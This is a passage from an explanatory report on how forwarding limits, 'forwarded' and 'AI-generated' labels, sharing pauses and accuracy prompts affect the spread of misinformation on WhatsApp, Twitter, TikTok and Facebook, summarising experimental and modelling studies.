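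The near-total reach is partly a result of the model's design, however. In the basic version, sharers never lose interest and the simulation runs until everyone has shared the message, so in a connected network no limit could have kept it from reaching everyone. In a second version, each message disappears after a set number of rounds. Messages that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and those that lasted 150 usually reached almost everyone. The researchers ran this version only with the limit of five, so it doesn't show how many more people the same messages would have reached under a limit of 20 or 256.

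Real messages don't last long. Of the images that appeared at least twice in the data, 80% were gone within two days. If a limit makes a message spread ten times more slowly, and people tire of it in two days, many of them will never see it, so the limit reduces the message's reach as well as its speed. But two days could still be enough for a message to spread widely. When the researchers converted simulation rounds into minutes, using the gaps they had observed between posts, 60% of the Indian users received the message within 200 minutes under the five-chat limit. In Indonesia, it took over two weeks for more than 80% of the users to become sharers.

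The groups in the study were also unusually good for spreading messages, since people had joined them to talk about politics and many were activists. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that such groups formed a "backbone" along which messages travel fast before they move into private chats. He gave an example from 2019, when Brazil's education minister claimed that university campuses were full of naked people. Circulation of old, unrelated pictures of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours, although the five-chat limit was already in place. So a limit of five doesn't prevent a sudden surge, though nobody knows how large the surge would have been without it.

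The simulation came before the one-chat rule of 2020, so it could not test it. Liu and colleagues' messages date from after the rule. Without earlier data to compare with, their study can't measure the rule's effect either, but it does show how messages spread while the rule was in force. The researchers could see when a message appeared in each group but not where it had come from, and they estimated that their data covered about 2% of the groups it passed through. They inferred the most likely chains from the timing, then worked out what the full cascade probably looked like.

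A group that received misinformation passed it on to an estimated 3.7 other groups on average, and the chain was an estimated 4.9 steps long. For messages that the fact-checker had not labelled, which were mostly ordinary, the figures were 2.9 groups and 4.5 steps. These differences multiply at each step, and harmful messages reached an estimated five times as many people as normal ones.

The fivefold gap is somewhat misleading because the fact-checker looked for harmful messages only among those with a count of five or more, which had already spread further than most. A fairer comparison is with harmless messages that also had a count of five or more. Even with every limit in place, the falsehoods and hate speech reached nearly twice as many people as these harmless ones.

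### Several modest measures together

If no single limit is enough, a platform could combine limits with other measures. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated the effect of such combinations on Twitter, where posts are public and researchers can count them. They identified 454 bursts of rapid sharing of false or misleading stories about the 2020 US election, with about 10.5 million posts in total.

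Their model runs in five-minute steps. The number of new posts in each step depends on how visible the story is. Its visibility rises when accounts post about it, more so if they have many followers, and fades as people lose interest. The researchers fitted the model to each burst separately, then reran it with various measures switched on. To check the model, they ran it with no measures, and it produced about 10.8 million posts in total, close to the real number.

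They first simulated a nudge, their term for anything that makes everyone slightly less likely to share, by reducing every account's audience by a fixed percentage. A 5% nudge cut the total number of posts by 15%, a 10% nudge by 26%, a 20% nudge by 40%, and a 40% nudge by 56%. The effect compounds, but less strongly than in the formula, which gives a 47% reduction for a 10% cut at an R of 0.9. Larger nudges also achieve less per percentage point, and the researchers thought it unlikely that any real nudge would have an effect much beyond 20%.

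Other measures had large effects only at implausible levels of enforcement. Removing every post about a false story within 30 minutes cut total posts by 94%, but no platform can identify every false story that quickly. A "virality circuit breaker" slows a fast-spreading story without deleting it, for example by no longer recommending it to users. Slowing every story by 10% after four hours cut total posts by 45%, but the effect was much smaller when the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories.

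The modest package used a small dose of each:

- a 10% nudge for everyone;
- a circuit breaker for 5% of the stories, which slows them by 10% after two hours;
- removal of a fifth of those slowed stories after four hours;
- permanent bans for accounts that Twitter had already removed, and for verified or very large accounts (over 100,000 followers) after they had spread three false stories.

Together these measures cut the total by 53%, about twice the reduction from the nudge alone. A more aggressive package, which cut the total by 63%, doubled the nudge, the strength of the circuit breaker and the share of stories it covered, halved the response times, and lowered the threshold for the three-strikes rule to 50,000 followers. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining measures, and strengthening them added only ten percentage points.

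Nobody has tested these packages in practice, since that would require Twitter to apply them to millions of people. The model was also fitted to data from Twitter when the platform had its own measures in place, which are only partly known, so its estimates may reflect the benefit of adding to those measures. The totals count every post about a story, including replies, some of which presumably disputed the claim.

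Twitter's results apply only partly to an encrypted app. WhatsApp can't remove or slow a false story on a fact-checker's advice, because it doesn't know which messages contain it. The one-chat rule is a crude circuit breaker that works without this information. It covers every story instead of 5% of them, but it starts only after five hops, affects harmless messages too, and fails whenever someone saves a picture and sends it as a new message.

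Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a "pause and reflect" step before forwarding during elections, which would not require reading messages. WhatsApp refused, arguing that more friction would further limit the spread of harmless messages. It also said the step would be hard to apply to one country's election, because more than 60 countries were voting that year and many citizens live abroad. Mozilla accepted that the difficulties were real but thought a company of that size could overcome them. WhatsApp had already set a separate limit for one country in 2018, when users in India could forward a message to up to five chats and users elsewhere to up to 20.

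## Do labels such as "forwarded" and "AI-generated" change what people believe and share?

Unlike WhatsApp's forwarding limits, which work whether or not anyone understands them, a label can slow a message only if people notice it, understand it as intended, and act on it. Researchers have studied two visible labels for text, WhatsApp's forward label and the "AI-generated" label (AI label). Several experiments found that these labels make people slightly more doubtful, but there is much less evidence that they make people share less.

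### What people make of the word "Forwarded"

WhatsApp introduced the forward label in July 2018. A forwarded message shows the word "Forwarded" and a single arrow. After five chats, the label changes to "Forwarded many times" with a double arrow. WhatsApp tells users that the label means a message originally came from someone other than the sender. *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), a report by the Everyday Misinformation Project at Loughborough University in the UK, says that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, also wants people to realise that the original source is unknown and reconsider whether the message is accurate. But neither label mentions accuracy, so readers have to think of checking it themselves.

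*Moving Forward Against Misinformation or Stepping Back?* (Tandoc, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by WhatsApp, tested whether the app's forward label changes how credible people find a message. The researchers showed 266 WhatsApp users in Singapore two messages about homosexuality, a divisive subject there. One message had the label and the other didn't. Both supported the same side, which varied between participants. Participants rated each message's credibility from 1 to 7, on questions such as whether it was accurate, fair and believable.

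The average rating was 3.27 with the label and 3.47 without it. The paper's statistics for this comparison are slightly inconsistent, but the result is statistically significant on either version. The difference is small compared with the effect people's own views can have. Participants with favourable attitudes towards gay people rated messages on their side 3.55 and messages on the other side 3.01, but the gap was only 0.13 among participants with unfavourable attitudes. The messages were opinions, so the experiment can't show whether the label makes people doubt false claims more than true ones. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants would forward the messages.

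To find out what people thought the label meant, the team interviewed 18 WhatsApp users aged 22 to 72 and held five focus groups with 46 younger people. Some understood it as WhatsApp intended. One man said he might have believed a health tip from a relative before the label existed, but now he could see it was a chain message and would be more cautious. Others took the label as a reason to trust a message. One participant trusted a professor's instructions because a research assistant had forwarded them, which the participant took to mean that the assistant hadn't changed them. Another thought a message with two arrows had been forwarded more often, "so it's more reliable".

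People also used the label to judge the sender. Some saw forwarding as lazy and felt that a person with something important to tell them would write it themselves. Several thought copying and pasting took more effort than forwarding. The man pasted the garlic message from an assistant, so his family might credit him with effort he didn't make. But older participants sometimes enjoyed getting forwarded messages. One woman said she was always happy to receive them because the senders wanted to share something with her.

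Some interview participants also found it less awkward to correct a forwarded message, a benefit that a credibility rating wouldn't measure. The sender hadn't written the message and so had less reason to take offence. When the man's sister forwards the garlic claim to a friend, the friend can reply that it's wrong without suggesting that she made it up.

### A warning that some people take as a recommendation

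Interviews can show how people interpret a label, but not how common each interpretation is. Researchers at Loughborough interviewed 102 people in the UK and published an exploratory report in June 2023. They then used what they had learned to design a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. The survey asked what the labels "Forwarded" and "Forwarded many times" indicate that a message might contain.

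Only about 10% of the UK's messaging users understood the labels as Meta intended, as a warning. About half didn't remember seeing them, didn't know what they meant or weren't sure. The most common misreading was that they marked viral entertainment, such as jokes or videos. Around 10% also took them as a sign that the content was accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant.

These misreadings make sense because Facebook and Twitter show how many times people have shared a post, and "Forwarded many times" looks a lot like one of those counts. Tandoc and colleagues note that share counts signal popularity, which can make readers more likely to agree with a post and share it. Someone who reads the label that way may conclude that a joke must be funny, or a health warning important, because so many people passed it on, and so may give the message more authority the further it spreads.

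Younger people were more likely to misinterpret the labels, while older people and those with less formal education were less likely to know about them. People who trusted what they saw on messaging apps, or who often took part in large groups of friends or workmates, were also more likely to misinterpret them. Those who used messaging apps most were less likely to take the labels as a sign of accuracy, but they still tended to associate them with jokes and popular content.

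Someone who can't explain the label in a survey may still trust a real message slightly less when it appears, and the Singapore experiment suggests that some people do. The two opposite readings of the label could also affect how far a message spreads. Suppose the label leads half of the 10% who understand it to hold back a message they would otherwise have forwarded. Sharing then falls by 5% at each hop. If the reproduction number was 0.9, it drops to 0.855, and the average cascade shrinks from 10 sharers to about 7. But if the label also makes the 10% who see it as a sign of quality forward 50% more, the two effects cancel and the average cascade stays at 10.

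Nobody has measured either effect. The label's effect is also hard to separate from that of the forwarding limits in WhatsApp's usage figures, because users can forward messages labeled "Forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time.

### "AI-generated" labels on headlines

A platform may add an AI label because the poster declared using AI, because software detected it, or because a law requires the label.

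*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. The first, run in the United States in 2023, used 16 news stories, half true and half false. Each story appeared as a Facebook-style post with a picture and either its original headline or a ChatGPT-written version. On a scale from 1 to 6, half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

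The researchers varied the labels across five groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline, and the third saw it on only half of them. The fourth saw it on half of the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half of the human-written ones. The fifth saw every false headline labeled as false.

When every AI-written headline had an AI label, accuracy ratings for those headlines fell by 0.21 points and sharing ratings by 0.12, though only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The drops were about the same for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines mistakenly labeled as AI were rated 0.12 to 0.20 points lower, depending on the comparison group. The "false" label had a much larger effect, cutting accuracy ratings by 0.58 points and sharing ratings by 0.52.

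In the group without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the original headlines, so the AI label roughly cancelled the advantage of the AI's wording. The same group rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, yet they were slightly more willing to share the false ones. If people share for reasons other than accuracy, a label that makes a headline seem a little less accurate may not do much to change who shares it.

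The second experiment, in March 2024, tested why the label caused doubt. Its 3,003 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom each rated ten headlines. Among participants who saw AI labels, some got no explanation. Others read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved the style, that a journalist had chosen the topic and AI had written a first draft, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

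The "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by about the same amount when it had no explanation as when participants believed that AI had done everything. It had no significant effect when they read that a journalist had been involved. People who see the label on its own therefore seem to assume that AI worked without supervision. As in the first experiment, the label without an explanation significantly lowered perceived accuracy, but the 0.10-point fall in willingness to share was not significant.

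### Labels on longer text

A family message is longer than a headline, and readers can weigh its argument as well as its label. Three experiments, all with data from 2024, used longer texts.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) had the best sample, 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy. It didn't change their support for the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general. The researchers didn't ask about sharing or compare a true article with a false one.

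Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and how news organisations use it, and the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller for them. Given the overall average, that implies the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If they are right, the label may cause less doubt now than it did in mid-2024. In a survey they cite, only 7% of people in the UK used ChatGPT every week at that time.

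*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% accepted that an AI had written the text, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring or disbelieving the label.

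The study may have missed a small effect, but its margin of error makes a large one unlikely. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the message's effect by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of it. Wang and colleagues think earlier findings disagree partly because many studies use volunteers from online panels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Altay and Gilardi also used volunteers and did find an effect. The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative. The messages also relied on evidence, which Gallegos and colleagues think readers may accept whatever its source. Neither of the two studies found that the label changed people's support for a policy.

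Neither study included falsehoods. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) did, and its material was closest to the garlic message. Li and Yang showed each of 800 people in China a true and a false health news item, and a true and a false health advertisement. Half of the participants saw every item with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI". Overall, the label had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. But its effect on sharing differed between true and false items, and it slightly raised willingness to share the false ones.

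This result would be worrying if it held up, because it would mean that a label designed to make people careful helped health misinformation. Some readers may see AI as knowledgeable or neutral, so the label works as a recommendation, like the double arrow on WhatsApp. The evidence is fragile, though. The paper describes the groups as randomly assigned, but according to its account of the procedure, the researchers recruited everyone for the labelled group first and everyone for the unlabelled group afterwards. A small difference could therefore come from who signed up at each stage. Most participants were men, and 92% had at least an undergraduate education, so they don't represent the older relatives in a typical family chat.

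### Does the label make people distrust true text?

The experiments give fairly good support to Germani and Spitale's worry that AI labels make people distrust accurate text. In Altay and Gilardi's data, the label reduced belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones, so it didn't help people tell them apart. It also reduced belief in true headlines written by people.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in marketplace book reviews, also summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it. Trust may fall most when people think they are seeing a mix of AI and human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles and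 attributed them either to AI or to a person. Attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants thought the set contained both kinds. A family chat is also a mix, since a relative may write one message and an assistant the next.

The penalty for any single message is small, around 0.2 points on five- or six-point scales, but it would apply to a lot of harmless text, including a nurse's leaflet that an assistant had tidied up. It would also affect people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their grammar. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had only polished a journalist's article, so a label that specified this might be a partial remedy. But whoever applied it would need to know whether AI had written the text or only polished it, and a watermark like Claude's can't always show that.

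### Does unlabelled text gain trust?

When a platform marks some false stories as false and misses others, readers can take a missing warning to mean that someone has checked the story and found it true. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* reports that the effect persists even after people learn how the labelling policy works.

The evidence on AI labels depends on the medium. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, found that participants believed true claims less often when a labelled AI image illustrated them. It also found that when some images had AI labels, participants more often believed misleading claims paired with unlabelled, human-made images. An old photograph of a flood can mislead as much as a synthetic one if someone attaches the wrong date and place, but it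 would never receive an AI label.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with text in both of their experiments and didn't find it. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points when other headlines had AI labels, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.11. An effect as large as the drop in ratings for labelled headlines is therefore unlikely, at least in the short term. The researchers had told participants that any AI-written headlines would be labelled, so participants had good reason to infer that a person had written the others. They seem to have done so without concluding that those headlines were more likely to be true.

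This may be because an unlabeled story seems to have passed a check if the platform labels false stories, whereas unlabeled text on a platform that labels AI writing seems only to have been written by a person, and most readers know that people can be wrong. Many readers don't even assume that a person wrote unlabeled text. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the participants who got no information about the author thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

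None of these studies followed people for longer than one session, so they can't show how people respond after years of seeing AI labels on some posts and not others. Readers might start to treat a missing label as a sign of quality, especially if platforms advertised their labelling as a defence against misinformation. For now, there is better evidence that AI labels reduce trust in true text than that missing labels increase trust in false text. Researchers have shown the second effect for images but not for writing.

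### The two labels compared

The table shows the average fall in perceived accuracy or credibility as a share of each rating scale's range. The studies used different texts and questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Label | Study | Fall in perceived accuracy or credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Forwarded" | Tandoc and colleagues | 3.3% |
| "AI-generated", headlines | Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 4.2% |
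| "AI-generated", headlines | Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | 2.4% |
| "AI-generated", news article | Wang and colleagues | 4.1% |
| "AI-generated", policy message | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change |
| "AI-generated", health content | Li and Yang | No significant change |
| "False", false headlines | Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 11.6% |

When "forwarded" and "AI-generated" labels affect belief at all, they have about the same effect. A "false" label adds a judgement about the claim. With the other two, readers have to guess how a message's history or authorship bears on its truth, and they guess differently.

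The two labels also fail in different ways. A message labeled "forwarded" has been forwarded, but copying the text removes the label. An AI label depends on an honest declaration or a working detector, so it can be missing from AI-generated text or appear on text a person wrote. The forwarded label may also change what people do in a conversation by making corrections less awkward. None of the experiments on AI labels tested for a comparable benefit.

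### A label that would help with the garlic message

The sister's friend, who has high blood pressure, has just received the garlic message with the word "Forwarded" above it. From the label, the friend learns only that the sister didn't write the message, which was probably obvious already. The Loughborough researchers recommend that warnings clearly mention possible misinformation and use a design that makes people stop and think. WhatsApp could follow the first recommendation without reading anyone's messages, by changing the label to something like "Passed along many times. WhatsApp has not checked whether this is true." That would be harder to mistake for a popularity count.

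A warning label on heavily forwarded messages would also appear on birthday greetings and flood alerts. If most such messages are harmless, as they were in the Uttar Pradesh sample, people might soon stop reading the label.

The garlic message is most accurately labeled as the sender's claim, worded by an AI assistant. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the label caused no significant doubt when readers knew that a person had chosen the topic and AI had written a draft. The friend would therefore probably trust the message about as much as if it had no label. A vaguer "AI-generated" label might cause slightly more doubt, but only by suggesting that no person was involved.

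The friend needs information about the claim and what to do next, for example: "Garlic water does not replace blood-pressure tablets. Stopping them can lead to a stroke. Talk to a doctor or pharmacist first." The "false" label in the headline experiment was already about three times as strong as the AI label, but this message goes further by explaining the danger. It also offers an alternative, because someone who stops believing the claim still has high blood pressure to deal with.

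Such a label requires someone to read the message and know that it is wrong. Fact-checkers can do that for posts that attract enough attention on a public social network, but not for messages in WhatsApp's encrypted chats. The assistant saw the text when the man asked for help with the wording, before the message had reached anybody, but it can't attach a visible label in the family chat.

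## What did Twitter's prompt to read before retweeting change?

In June 2020 Twitter (now X) tested a prompt for people who were about to share an article without opening it. Unlike a label, which affects the person who receives a message, the prompt was meant to influence the sender. Wagner (2020) reported in *Read before you RT* that the test covered only the Android app at first.

The prompt appeared when a user tapped the retweet button on a post whose link they hadn't opened. It read "Want to read this before retweeting?" and offered to open the article, but users could still retweet without opening it. The Verge (2020) describes the version Twitter rolled out in autumn 2020 as a line above the usual retweet menu warning that "headlines don't tell the full story".

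Twitter didn't have to judge any article to run this prompt, because the app only checked whether the user had opened the link. Some Republican lawmakers still called it censorship after seeing it on right-leaning articles, although it appeared on links of every kind. The check was also a crude measure of reading, since it prompted people who had read the story in a newspaper and missed those who had opened the link and closed it a second later.

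Consumer Reports asked Twitter how widely it was testing the prompt and got no answer. Bill Fitzgerald, a misinformation researcher at the organisation, thought the pause might help with misleading headlines but would not stop people who spread falsehoods on purpose. He suggested also telling other users when someone appeared to have shared an article without reading it. This would add a provenance signal to the prompt and make people consider their reputation when deciding whether to share, but it would also make their reading habits public.

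### Forty per cent more than what?

Twitter published its results in September 2020, after three months. According to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020), people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Twitter also said that some people decided not to retweet after opening the article. It planned to extend the prompt to all users and to make it smaller for anyone who had already seen it.

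Both percentages are relative changes, and Twitter didn't give the starting level. Suppose 20 in every 100 people who retweeted an article had opened it first. A 33% rise would bring that to about 27, so about 73 would still share it unopened. The same rise would add fewer than two people if the starting level was 5 in 100, and about 20 if it was 60.

Twitter also didn't publish how many retweets people dropped, the number that matters most for a cascade. In the example with 20 in 100, seven more people open the article. If two of those seven then decide not to retweet it, sharing falls by 2%. A reproduction number of 0.9 would drop to 0.882, and the average cascade would shrink from 10 sharers to about 8.5. People who gave up at the prompt without opening anything would reduce sharing further, but Twitter didn't publish their number either.

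Twitter also did not report whether the prompt affected false articles more than true ones, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. Opening an article helps when an accurate story has a careless headline, because the reader can notice the mismatch. When the whole story is invented, the reader finds more invented detail and may come away more convinced. A message without a link, such as the garlic one, would never trigger the prompt. A similar prompt on an assistant's copy button would reach people who already had the full text in front of them.

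The results don't show whether the effect lasted beyond the test, and they count opening an article as reading it. In December 2020, as it ended a different experiment, Twitter still defended the idea, saying that prompting people to read articles "leads to more informed sharing", according to 9to5Mac. The company has since changed its owner, its name and many of its policies, and it is unclear whether X still shows the prompt.

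### Steering people to quote

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began a broader experiment, which ended that December. Instead of sharing a post at once, the retweet button opened a box for adding a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". Anyone who left the box empty could retweet as before, according to MacRumors' *Twitter Kills Quote Tweet Prompt, Returns Retweet Action to Original Behavior* (2020).

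Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, while the two combined fell by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up about 6% of all sharing. For every 100 shares before the change, retweets fell from about 94 to 72, and quote tweets rose from about six to nearly eight.

Twitter had hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. By this arithmetic, for every 200 shares before the change, Twitter gained roughly one new comment of 25 characters or more and lost about 40 shares.

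Twitter restored the old button on 16 December because, it said, the comments people added were thin. Yet a month earlier it had written that the change slowed misleading information simply because people shared less of everything. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms often put efficiency ahead of deliberation and trust to increase engagement and advertising revenue. A change that cuts all sharing by a fifth is expensive for such a business, regardless of its effect on falsehoods.

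The 20% figure compares sharing before and after the change, with an election in between, so other causes may have contributed. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined news sharing more closely, using over 160,000 tweets by US media outlets. Retweets of the outlets' posts fell by more than 15% on average, as Morales explains in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023). The drop was no larger for outlets where misinformation was more common, and if anything slightly smaller. Because the comparison rates outlets rather than individual articles, it could miss a difference between true and false stories from the same outlet.

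Retweets of liberal outlets fell by more than 20%, while those of conservative outlets fell by only 5%, because conservative users changed their behaviour less in response to the same pause. If each side had started with 100 retweets, liberal outlets would have ended with about 80 and conservative outlets with about 95, raising the conservative share of the total from 50% to about 54%. The outlets also lost visits to their websites.

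### Pauses on selected posts

Both of Twitter's measures applied regardless of what a post claimed. In early 2021 TikTok introduced a pause only for videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not confirm. The company removes videos that they find to be false. According to Gina Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok, viewers saw a banner on the video saying that its content was unverified. If they tried to share it, a second message reminded them of this, and they had to choose "cancel" or "share anyway".

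In TikTok's test, viewers shared these videos at a 24% lower rate, and likes fell by 7%. Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* reports that the 24% drop was measured against a control group. This makes it better evidence than Twitter's before-and-after figures, though Irrational Labs, a behavioural design company, helped create the messages and so was assessing its own work. The 24% is the combined effect of the banner and the pause. The pause came only when someone tried to share, so the fall in likes suggests that the banner had some effect by itself.

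TikTok's pause applied only to unverified videos, so it could reduce their share of what people passed on. It would also slow genuine videos that can't be confirmed, such as some footage from the first hour of an earthquake.

Facebook has published more detail than either company about how the effect of a pause fades. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised test by Facebook staff. People in one group who tried to share a link that mentioned COVID-19 saw a box with basic information about the source website and a link to Facebook's COVID-19 page. They could press "Continue" or "Go back". People in the other group went straight to the usual sharing window.

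People abandoned the share 45.82% of the time. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases, and otherwise cancelled by clicking outside the box. Some may only have wanted the box to go away. Others might have abandoned the share anyway, but comparison with the control group can't show how many, since that group had no box to cancel. The abandonment rate also fell as people got used to the box. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the rate dropped by 25 percentage points between the first time and the tenth, levelling off at around the fifth.

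The effect on what people saw was much smaller. Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation fell by 5.25%, while views of all links fell by 0.44%. For health links the figures were 12.90% and 1.53%. Misinformation became a smaller part of what people saw, which doesn't seem to have happened with Twitter's quote box. One possible reason is that Facebook's box gave people information about the source as well as making them wait. The test may understate the benefit, because many of the people who would have received a cancelled share weren't in the group that saw the box.

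### Why a plain pause leaves the mix alone

Suppose people on a platform share 1,000 posts in a day, 100 of them false. A pause that stops one share in five, for true and false posts alike, leaves 800 shares, 80 of them false. The proportion of false posts is still 10%, so someone who scrolls past 50 shared posts will see about five false ones, as before. The pause lowers that proportion only if it stops false posts at a higher rate than true ones. If it stopped 30 of the 100 false posts and 90 of the 900 true ones, the proportion would fall to about 8%.

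Laura Jahn, Vincent Hendricks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a computer model of networks such as X, Bluesky and Mastodon, published in *npj Complexity* in 2025 and summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025). In the model, a small friction, such as a pop-up message, reduced the number of shares but didn't necessarily improve the average quality of what people shared. Adding a short quiz, with questions such as how to define misinformation and what the platform does about it, raised the average quality significantly.

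The model can show what would happen if people learned from a quiz, but not whether they would learn from it. Real users might tap through the questions as quickly as possible, much as Facebook's users grew used to the box. Jahn and Hendricks plan a field study to find out, and hope a platform will help.

Users may also react to a measure in ways that a simple estimate ignores. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, simulated banning accounts that spread low-quality content. The most effective bans achieved less when the simulation included the remaining users' responses, because those users reshared more. The study didn't cover pauses before sharing, but fewer shares also leave room in a feed for other content.

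The rule about the mix has an exception, because an equal cut at every hop shrinks the cascades of more contagious messages proportionally more. Suppose a false message has a reproduction number of 0.9 and a true one 0.5. A pause that stops one sharer in ten at each hop nearly halves the false message's cascade, as in the WhatsApp example, but shrinks the true one's only from 2 sharers to about 1.8. A plain pause therefore improves the mix when falsehoods are more contagious, as they seemed to be in the Uttar Pradesh WhatsApp groups, and worsens it when the more contagious message is true, such as a genuine flood warning. Ershov and Morales's results show no sign that low-quality news outlets lost proportionally more shares in this way on Twitter.

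The closest thing to a test of a plain pause on real people is an experiment run during the 2022 US midterm elections. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and asked whether they wanted to retweet one. With no measure in place, 28.0% chose a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. Another group learned that they would have to confirm their choice with an extra click. The share choosing a false tweet was 3.6 percentage points lower in that group, and the share choosing a true one didn't change, so false tweets fell from about 49% of the choices to 45%.

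That is a little better than a plain pause would predict. Guriev and colleagues explain it with a statistical model of why people share. An extra click makes all sharing slightly more annoying, but it also gives people time to think about their reputation for being well informed, which discourages sharing false news and encourages sharing true news. For true tweets, the two effects roughly cancel out.

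The finding is fragile because, with fewer than 800 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.6 points about one time in ten. The researchers also recorded people's choices before anyone had made the extra click, so they measured how people responded to expecting the click.

In the experiment's group with no measure, 57.7% said they would retweet something, but only 13.9% went on to press a button that looked like Twitter's own, and 11.3% completed the retweet. Paid survey participants may never have meant to post anything, so the drop-off on a real feed would probably be smaller.

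A more demanding interruption had a bigger effect on both kinds of tweet. Offering people links to fact-checks of the two false tweets before they chose what to share reduced sharing of false tweets by 13.6 points and of true ones by 7.8. The only measure in the experiment that reduced sharing of false tweets and increased sharing of true ones was a one-screen reminder that a lot of false news circulates on social media.

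## Do reminders to think about accuracy reduce the sharing of false news?

The one-screen reminder that Guriev and colleagues tested is an accuracy prompt, a short message that reminds people to consider whether content is true before they share it. The prompt doesn't identify which stories are false, so nobody has to check each one first, and an encrypted app could show it without reading any messages. How well it can work depends on why people share falsehoods.

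### Why people share things they don't believe

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, weighed three explanations for why people share false news. People may believe the story. They may care more about helping their political side than about the truth. Or they may care about the truth but not be thinking about it, because a social media feed draws their attention to other things, such as what will please their friends. A reminder would mainly help in the third case.

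To see whether belief explains sharing, the researchers showed 36 headlines, half true and half false, to about 1,000 Americans. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second was only 6 points more willing to share them. Headlines that suited a participant's party gained 10 points in perceived accuracy and 19 in willingness to share. For example, one false headline reported the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51% would consider sharing it.

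In a second survey, people rated accuracy as more important to their sharing than whether a post was surprising, funny, interesting or in line with their politics. But they may have said so without meaning it. A better test is to remind people about accuracy and see whether they change what they share, since a reminder should have no effect on people who don't care about accuracy.

Researchers usually score such tests by sharing discernment:

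sharing discernment = rate of sharing true items − rate of sharing false items

Discernment is the percentage of true headlines people would share minus the percentage of false ones, so it measures how well they choose, not how many false headlines they share. If people would share 40 of 100 true headlines and 34 of 100 false ones, their discernment is 6 percentage points. A reminder that lowers false shares to 31 raises discernment to 9 points. A pause that stops one share in five, whether true or false, leaves 32 true shares and 27 false ones. Discernment then falls to 5 points, even though the pause prevents more than twice as many false shares as the reminder.

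Pennycook and colleagues first tested a reminder in two experiments with about 1,500 people in total. One group began by judging the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines. Discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, was 2.0 times as large with the reminder in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in the other. People became less willing to share false headlines and no less willing to share true ones.

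A third experiment, with 1,268 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, gave a similar result. Some participants instead judged how funny the first headline was, and this had no effect. So the effect came from thinking about accuracy, not from the extra task.

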